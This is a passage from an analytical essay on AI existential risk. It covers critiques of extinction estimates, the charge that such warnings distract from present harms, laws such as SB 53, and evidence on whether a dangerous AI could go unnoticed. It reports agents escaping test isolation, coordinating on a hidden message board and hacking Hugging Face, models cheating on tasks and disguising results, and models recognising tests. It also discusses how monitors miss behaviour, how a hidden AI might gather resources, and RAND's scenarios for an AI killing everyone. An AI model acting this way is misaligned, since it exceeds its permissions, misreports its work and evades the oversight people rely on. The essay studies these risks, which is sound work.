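In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to estimates of the probability of extinction by AI, which they describe as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from the rules of the game. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no exact model, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, and people's judgements often differ by a factor of ten or more.

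Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because measurements now cannot settle what people will do later.

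The comparison is a good argument for research but a weaker one for waiting until the research is finished. Unlike an asteroid, whose course doesn't depend on whether astronomers are watching, an AI with hidden aims might behave well for as long as it was being observed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. The AI Futures Project objects in particular to classifying a risk as "speculative" and then giving speculative risks low priority.

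Richards and colleagues make a different objection. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite cost multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outweigh every other concern. That is a fair reason to reject infinite costs, but the case for worrying about extinction does not need them:

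0.01 × 8 billion people = 80 million expected deaths

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean about 8,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Whether extinction deserves priority therefore depends heavily on how likely it is. Richards and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely", which is itself a rough estimate. A critic who says this cannot consistently add that nobody can judge the probability at all.

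Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake. They give no probabilities and say they are describing the median outcome, the middle of the range of possible futures. But someone could agree with them about the median and still fear a one-in-twenty chance of something far worse.

They think governments should prefer measures that people with very different beliefs can accept, and that would do little harm if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. A policy that restricts people's freedom would need a stronger justification than one that funds better defences.

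In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with little support. They write that nobody can prove or disprove the futures these papers describe, only judge how plausible they are. Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and some expected it to become conscious or aware of its own mortality. That is a weakness in those papers, but Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments do not require a conscious AI. The review also left out books and blogs, where much of the case for the silent killer scenario appears.

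### The charge of distraction

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Swoboda and colleagues describe others who made the same complaint around that time. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, questioned the motives of people who praise AI, invest in it and then warn that it may destroy humanity. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the complaint and also claimed that extinction is very unlikely. The complaint came from inside the industry too, where Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention.

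Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though they could not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that both sides of this argument tend to overlook poorer countries such as Kenya, where people were already dealing with organised misinformation before today's chatbots existed.

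Richards and colleagues give the fullest argument that a focus on extinction would distract from present harms. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. They also think that putting extinction first could make present harms harder to deal with, but that work on present harms would not make extinction more likely.

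The warnings of September 2026 revived the complaint. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI that month, as they had about once a year since 2023. Sinha thinks that fear of rogue machines and excitement about miraculous ones both rest on bad metaphors, which misdirect public concern. That same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. His speech fits the *Nature* editorial's prediction that talk of doomsday would encourage countries to race, though he could have had many other reasons for wanting to win.

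Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument and find little evidence for it. Critics say that talk of extinction brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives dominated policy in other industries long before AI, usually by playing risks down. They also cite a 2023 analysis in which the blogger Erich Grunewald found that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown.

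Their reply makes a large distraction look less likely, though they accept that there could be some distraction. Much of their evidence is individual examples from 2023 and 2024, which cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the reply, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

### An experimental test

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines, and every other participant saw five news headlines with short opening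 texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

If the charge were right, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the average difference between the two groups. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

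| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (first) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, three or four would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the claim that warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

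This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about other harms. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of heavy coverage, and it doesn't address the scarcity that worries Richards and colleagues. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a committee with one afternoon for hearings has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to questions about funding, expertise or what regulators attend to.

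Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that Americans worry both about human survival and about AI more generally. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. This is compatible with the findings of Hoes and Gilardi, because people can worry about something they consider fairly unlikely. Neither question required people to choose between fears, so the polls cannot show whether one fear displaces another.

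### What the laws cover

Bareis and colleagues argue that fear of extinction has already shaped policy. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech in September 2023. The Commission later appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a group drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

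Attention to extreme risks has not stopped legislators from working on other issues, though it may have taken up time they would have spent on them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and that same month he signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI-related bills that year, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

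The laws that followed focus on disasters much smaller than extinction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets severe harm from the most advanced models and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

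The European code's chapter on safety lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The EU AI Act, on which the code is based, also covers more familiar harms. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and regulates AI that employers use to choose staff.

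Most of the harms that Smith described fall outside SB 53. An algorithm that wrongly cut off benefits to 100,000 families would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. Nor would slow decline of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it has no single incident. An AI that killed everyone would pass the threshold, but nobody would be left to enforce the law. The most useful provision against such an AI therefore applies earlier, requiring developers to report a model that deceives them outside of a test to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

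Companies can report only the incidents they notice, and the rules may not cover all of those. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like the attack on Hugging Face, and that the European duty to report also has important limits.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further than SB 53. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. Someone who worries about deepfakes or biased software could support SB 53 without believing that superintelligence is near, but the ban makes far more sense to someone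 who already fears superintelligence.

### Safeguards for both concerns, and for only one

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues for caring about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, describes one such connection in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), which he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He worries about automated fraud, mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power, which he considers more likely than extinction. He also expects them to come first, since an AI able to kill everyone would arrive after AIs able to do lesser harm. Policies against the lesser harms would then be among the best ways to prepare for the greatest one, and more people would support them.

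Carlini admits that this argument fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, because people would have no time to react. It could also fail if people got used to the earlier harms. The silent killer scenario is a hard case for a similar reason, since an AI waiting to strike would avoid causing alarm. But less careful AIs and human criminals would probably have caused plenty of alarm by then.

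Some safeguards help with both concerns, others help with only one, and a few help with one while making the other worse. The table gives examples, several from Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Safeguard | Effect on the risk from a hidden, hostile AI | Effect on present or better-understood harms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Could expose hidden aims or preparations | Could expose careless or dishonest companies |
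| Stronger computer security in hospitals and power grids | Gives an AI fewer ways to gain power | Protects against human attackers |
| Research on how AIs manipulate people | Makes human helpers harder to recruit | Reduces fraud and propaganda |
| A right to challenge automated decisions about benefits or jobs | Little or none | Helps people whom software has treated wrongly |
| Removing bias from training data | Little or none | Makes decisions fairer |
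| A ban on superintelligence | Could prevent the danger if countries enforced it | Little effect on AI already in use |
| Licences that limit who may build powerful AI | Easier for governments to watch a few developers | May concentrate wealth and power |
| Free release of powerful models | Harder to contain a dangerous AI | More competition and wider access to defences |

The first three rows are the easiest to agree on. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that people on both sides already supported transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had not yet taken concrete steps on any of them.

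As the last two rows show, agreeing to worry about everything cannot settle the argument about attention. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict limits on who may have powerful AI. They argue that limits would gain little time, because rivals catch up with the best models within months, and that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to enforce the limits. They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody recovers from the first serious failure.

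In the 2025 essay, they recommend that governments cautiously promote open models and competition for now, and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. That is sensible as long as governments could see a change for the worse, but if an AI hid its progress, they would not know to change course.

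## Could an AI become dangerous without anyone noticing?

People might fail to notice three things about a dangerous AI. Its abilities might exceed what its developers have measured, its aims might differ from the ones it displays, and it might be making preparations, such as gathering computers, money or helpers. Evidence about one of these is poor evidence about the others. A company could know exactly how capable a model is without knowing what it would do with its abilities, or could discover a hostile aim in a model too weak to act on it. A danger that a few engineers know about can also still surprise everyone else.

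### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Developers can miss a model's ability even when the model isn't hiding it. They give the model hard tasks and learn the limits of its ability from the ones it fails. Once it passes nearly all of them, they can't tell how much more it can do.

In June 2026, METR, an American research group that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that had been beyond every public model METR had tested, and METR could not work out an upper limit on its abilities from the results. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR also considered past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research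 projects lasting several weeks.

By August, Anthropic's best tests of automated research had become too easy as well, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research and development (R&D) were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

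Outsiders and developers can also disagree about whether a model has already crossed a line, even when the model has hidden nothing. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research that is meant to give early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so the public can read METR's conclusions but check little of the reasoning behind them.

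A model might also do badly on purpose. Christiano argues that training should weed out models that hold back, because developers push hard for impressive performance. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay about Anthropic's reasoning, still treats deliberate underperformance as hard to detect. Anthropic lists two related limits to its assessment: its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

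All this makes it quite likely that developers will sometimes misjudge a model's abilities by a few months' worth of progress. It is much weaker evidence that a model could become superintelligent while its developers thought it ordinary. METR found the Mythos 5 results consistent with steady progress, and a hidden leap as large as Yudkowsky fears would have to happen between rounds of testing. That would be possible if an AI could improve itself very quickly, and then better tests would help only if developers ran them often enough.

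### Aims, and models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published early in the year, found that the AI systems of the time were not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Axios adds that an AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. AI agents have since broken into the computers of several companies, so the conclusion is already somewhat out of date on at least one of those abilities.

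AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell whether they are being evaluated or in real use, and can change their behaviour accordingly.

This is a different problem from rare misbehaviour, which developers can deal with by testing more. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000. A thousand test conversations would have about a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong:

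0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

With 50,000 conversations, that chance falls below 1%. But if the model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, even a million tests that it can recognise might not reveal the misbehaviour.

METR raised this concern in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's checks, which had missed some misbehaviour. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is decent evidence that the model isn't careless or erratic, but it is poor evidence against a treacherous turn, which would also start with a long stretch of good behaviour.

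Most of the deception researchers have caught so far is cheating on assigned tasks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group assess the risks from AI agents the companies used internally. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment*, an automated summary of the report, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. In one case, a model disguised what it had done. But METR observed no model seeking power over the long term, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

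The 16% figure shows that present training methods produce models that sometimes misrepresent their own work, and that developers keep using them because they are useful anyway. It is not a general rate of dishonesty, because models cheat more on hard tasks than on easy ones, and it cannot include cheating that nobody caught. A model can also fake a result to pass a test without having a plan that extends beyond the test.

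### METR's review of Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed argument that its models' aims do not pose a serious danger. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

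Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about will do little harm. The report also considers misalignment that Anthropic has not found, and calls severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely". If a model were misaligned in this way, the report claims only that Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Even by Anthropic's own account, then, avoiding a catastrophe depends a good deal on no such model existing.

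In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk as of July low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

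There is good reason to trust evidence of limited abilities more than evidence of good aims or effective monitoring. If a model repeatedly fails at something a takeover would require, a tester can see the failure directly, and the model's aims matter much less for the moment. Good aims are harder to establish because a model that recognizes tests could conceal bad ones. To show that monitoring would stop the model, a company has to know what its monitors miss. Anthropic had some trouble with this even where nobody suspected the AI of hiding anything. According to rud.is, a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months.

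METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on AI's limited abilities for reassurance a year earlier. As far as anyone can tell, this was correct both times. But the reassurance weakens with each new model, and the tests that would show when it no longer holds are becoming too easy.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no review could have settled the matter with present methods. She wrote that companies report good scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

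### What a hidden project would leave behind

An AI with hidden aims would still need to gather the means to act on them. This is harder to hide than the aims themselves, because people own or handle most of what the AI would need.

| What the project needs | What traces it leaves | Who might notice | Why they might misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Server records, electricity use, rental bills | AI developers and data centre operators | AI companies already run vast numbers of agents |
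| Money | Payments, account records, stolen funds | Banks, tax authorities and victims of theft | Many agents have permission to spend money |
| Materials and equipment | Orders, deliveries, customs records | Suppliers, shippers and inspectors | Most materials have ordinary uses |
| Human helpers | Messages, wages, people who talk | Colleagues, police and the helpers themselves | Helpers may think they work for a normal business |

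Computing power is easier for an AI to get unnoticed than materials or human helpers, since the AI already runs on somebody's machines. Materials are probably the hardest, because somebody has to make, move and store them. Human helpers are unpredictable, and one who became suspicious could expose the project, as a whistleblower nearly does in *AI 2027*.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies "indications and warning" to loss of control. In this method from intelligence work, analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. It suits this problem because no single trace in the table would prove much, but several together might.

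A long project also gives observers many chances to catch it, but only if their mistakes are independent. In artificial scenarios, the monitors in METR's assessment caught more than 80% of bad behaviour, by URIBurner's account. If a monitor had an 80% chance of catching each of three suspicious steps, and each chance were independent, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time:

0.2³ = 0.008

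If one blind spot caused it to miss all three, the figure would still be 20%. Different kinds of monitors run by different organisations are less likely to share a blind spot.

According to URIBurner's summary, METR concluded that in early 2026 agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very robust. This fits the general pattern that a small project can hide among a company's legitimate work, but one large enough to threaten humanity would have to grow well beyond that work.

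An AI might avoid this difficulty by preparing in the open, as the AI does in *AI 2027*. Customs inspectors and banks would find nothing irregular, so noticing the danger would depend on discovering the AI's aims.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a well-documented case of AI agents gathering resources without permission. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the tasks.

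In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to 8 May, two months earlier, when an agent in training tried to get internet access because it could not finish a task without it. Four days later, another agent left a note in a shared storage area asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note, added their own, and began using the storage area as a message board.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this several times. In late May an internal team observed agents using the board and going online when they should not have. On 27 June staff traced a security tool's alarm to agents in the ExploitGym tests but decided that the tests could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled a server, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of it. Staff shut the server down and fixed several flaws, but the leaders in charge of the response did not realise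 how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's main systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the attack. Its staff then used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the days it would normally take. When the company announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July and linked it to the attack a day later. That was 73 days after the first agent had tried to get online, and nearly eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had first seen the message board.

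The agents were not especially stealthy, since they left records that people saw but misunderstood. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), from the AI safety newsletter MINT Research, reports that monitors reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI was not running them during these tests. This is encouraging evidence that monitoring could give early warning, provided that models keep reasoning in words people can read.

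Experts disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said they had not, because they had cheated at a task someone gave them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the term fitted, because attacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Neither suggested that the agents had a malicious goal of their own. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. According to MINT Research, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran.

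The case is therefore strong evidence that a large group of agents can share tools and stolen passwords for weeks without the people in charge understanding it, but weak evidence of hidden long-term aims. The account of the earlier missed signals comes from OpenAI. The outside researchers could say little about those signals because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

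Anthropic took even longer to find one of its own incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out and found nothing else as serious.

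Anthropic discovered these events because it kept records, but it found the January one about seven months late. Using Claude to check Claude's transcripts may also be a weakness. It is probably a good way to find accidents, but if a family of models shared a hidden aim, the model doing the checking might share it too.

### Would a warning shot be enough?

People who expect AI to improve gradually tend to think that weaker systems will fail in public before stronger ones can kill everyone. Some AIs would try to seize resources too early or be careless, and the resulting scare would make people act. If they are right, AI is unlikely to kill everyone without warning.

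Events in the summer of 2026 gave this argument some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its Astra model. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, to improve safety. Cotra wrote in September that these incidents, along with the speed of AI progress, had persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that development should slow down soon. One warning also helped uncover others, since Anthropic went looking for incidents only after OpenAI's became public.

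Yudkowsky and others who expect a hidden build-up reply that the systems that give warnings are careless ones, and that a system capable of winning would wait. Fixing the careless systems might not help much. OpenAI found that its own training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by improper means. One agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and received full credit. OpenAI may remove the cause if it stops rewarding such behaviour, but if it only penalises the cases it catches, the models that do best may be those that are harder to catch.

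This reply is strongest if one AI, or a group with shared aims, becomes far more capable than the rest. It is weaker if many companies have models of similar ability, because all of those models would have to wait, and one that acted recklessly could expose the others.

Another reply is that a warning does no good if nobody understands it. OpenAI, for example, restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never meant to release. A regulator might therefore not hear about the next incident.

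Companies also have some freedom in how they interpret a warning. In its report, OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and treated it as a failure of both alignment and security, according to CyberScoop. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly an ordinary one and for publishing almost none of the agents' reasoning. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents came from a faulty set-up and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei agreed the company could have handled this better. The original explanation had some basis, because Claude had been told that nothing it attacked was real. Most warnings will probably be this ambiguous, which leaves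 room for a company to choose the more convenient interpretation.

The slowdowns of 2026 were partial and mostly voluntary, and OpenAI has since released Astra. It is too early to say whether the companies would hold back for longer if the next incident were worse, or whether people would be used to such news by then.

Several observations would support the view that warnings can be relied on. Companies might catch unauthorised behaviour within hours, where OpenAI took weeks. Researchers might find hidden aims in weak models and show that the same methods work on stronger ones. Or a company might keep an expensive safeguard in place long after press coverage had died down.

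The other side would gain support if investigators kept finding serious incidents months late, or if companies resumed risky work before they understood what had gone wrong. It would be even more worrying if a model behaved perfectly in every test it recognised but worse in tests it didn't recognise.

A fall in the number of incidents would fit both views, as in Karnofsky's story about early failures, because models might have become safer or only more careful not to get caught. To tell which, researchers would have to compare how models behave when they expect to be watched with how they behave when they have no reason to expect it.

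## Could every human be killed, and could the AI survive it?

An AI that stayed hidden until it was ready would still have to kill about 8.2 billion people, spread over every continent, and then keep itself running without them.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published one of the few detailed studies of the question, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

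Vermeer describes his team's method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction. They worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which many people already regard as threats to human existence.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered a government giving an AI a role in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI seizing control of the weapons. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer expects some people to survive, because humanity is too dispersed to target directly and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The resulting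 fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team could not rule out an AI using disease to kill everyone, according to the report's conclusion, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer thinks engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them another way. It would also need human help or capable robots to do the physical work.

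The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. Vermeer and colleagues called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what an AI would contribute. Somebody would have to make the gases on an industrial scale and hide the production from international monitors.

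They concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough.
4. It can survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people greatly value its benefits. He would rather cut the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent warming gases and improve the monitoring of new diseases. These measures would help whether the attacker was a human or an AI.

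The objective of causing extinction is the most doubtful item on the list. Vermeer says none of his three scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right because each requires a long, deliberate effort. But this does not apply to Bostrom's AI, which kills people as a side effect of covering the planet with its own machinery. The objective also doesn't have to be an ultimate one. An AI whose only ultimate goal was to be safe from interference might adopt extinction as a means to that end and pursue it just as thoroughly.

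### Why the last few thousand people are the hardest to kill

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave a population about the size of a large city:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer writes that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000, an AI would have to kill more than 99.99996% of people:

1 − (3,000 / 8,200,000,000) ≈ 0.9999996

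These percentages don't show where the survivors live, which is important. If a disease killed 99.99% of people evenly everywhere, a town of 50,000 would have five survivors, who might never find enough others to start again. If it missed one island of 3,000 people but killed everyone else, far fewer people would survive, but they would have one another, their homes and their usual sources of food. An attacker therefore has to worry more about how many places its weapon reaches than about how deadly the weapon is. A weapon that reached 99.9% of humanity and killed everyone it reached would leave 8.2 million people alive.

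Isolated communities are hard to reach even in ordinary times, because few people visit them. Once they heard that people elsewhere were dying, they would turn visitors away, and many other people would try to hide. The AI would then be looking for small groups who knew they were in danger, while its own resources shrank. Vermeer and colleagues write that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

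This is a strong reason to doubt that a single sudden attack could kill everyone. To kill everyone at once, an AI would need its weapon in place near every community before the first person died, including in remote places, where people are most likely to notice anything unusual. Otherwise the killing would take at least two stages, and the survivors of the first would know about it. *AI 2027* describes a second stage, in which drones go after the people the biological weapons miss.

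Extinction might still follow an incomplete attack. RAND's team notes that an AI could combine several methods, so that none had to be almost perfect alone. They add that a small population living in the ruins of a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Humanity could therefore die out some time after an attack that left enough people to recover, which makes extinction more likely, though it would not be sudden.

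### Taking control first and killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, rejected RAND's conclusion a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that Vermeer and colleagues gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods that people already know about. It said they were trying to predict the plans of something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

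That is a fair limit on what the study can prove, since showing that three methods would probably fail does not show that every method would. But a reader of the reply complained that it offered no concrete alternative, and pointed out that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. The possibility of unknown methods makes RAND's conclusion uncertain, but it hardly justifies confidence in the opposite conclusion.

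The Observatory's other objection does more damage. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. When German bombers destroyed much of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered:

1,150 / 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

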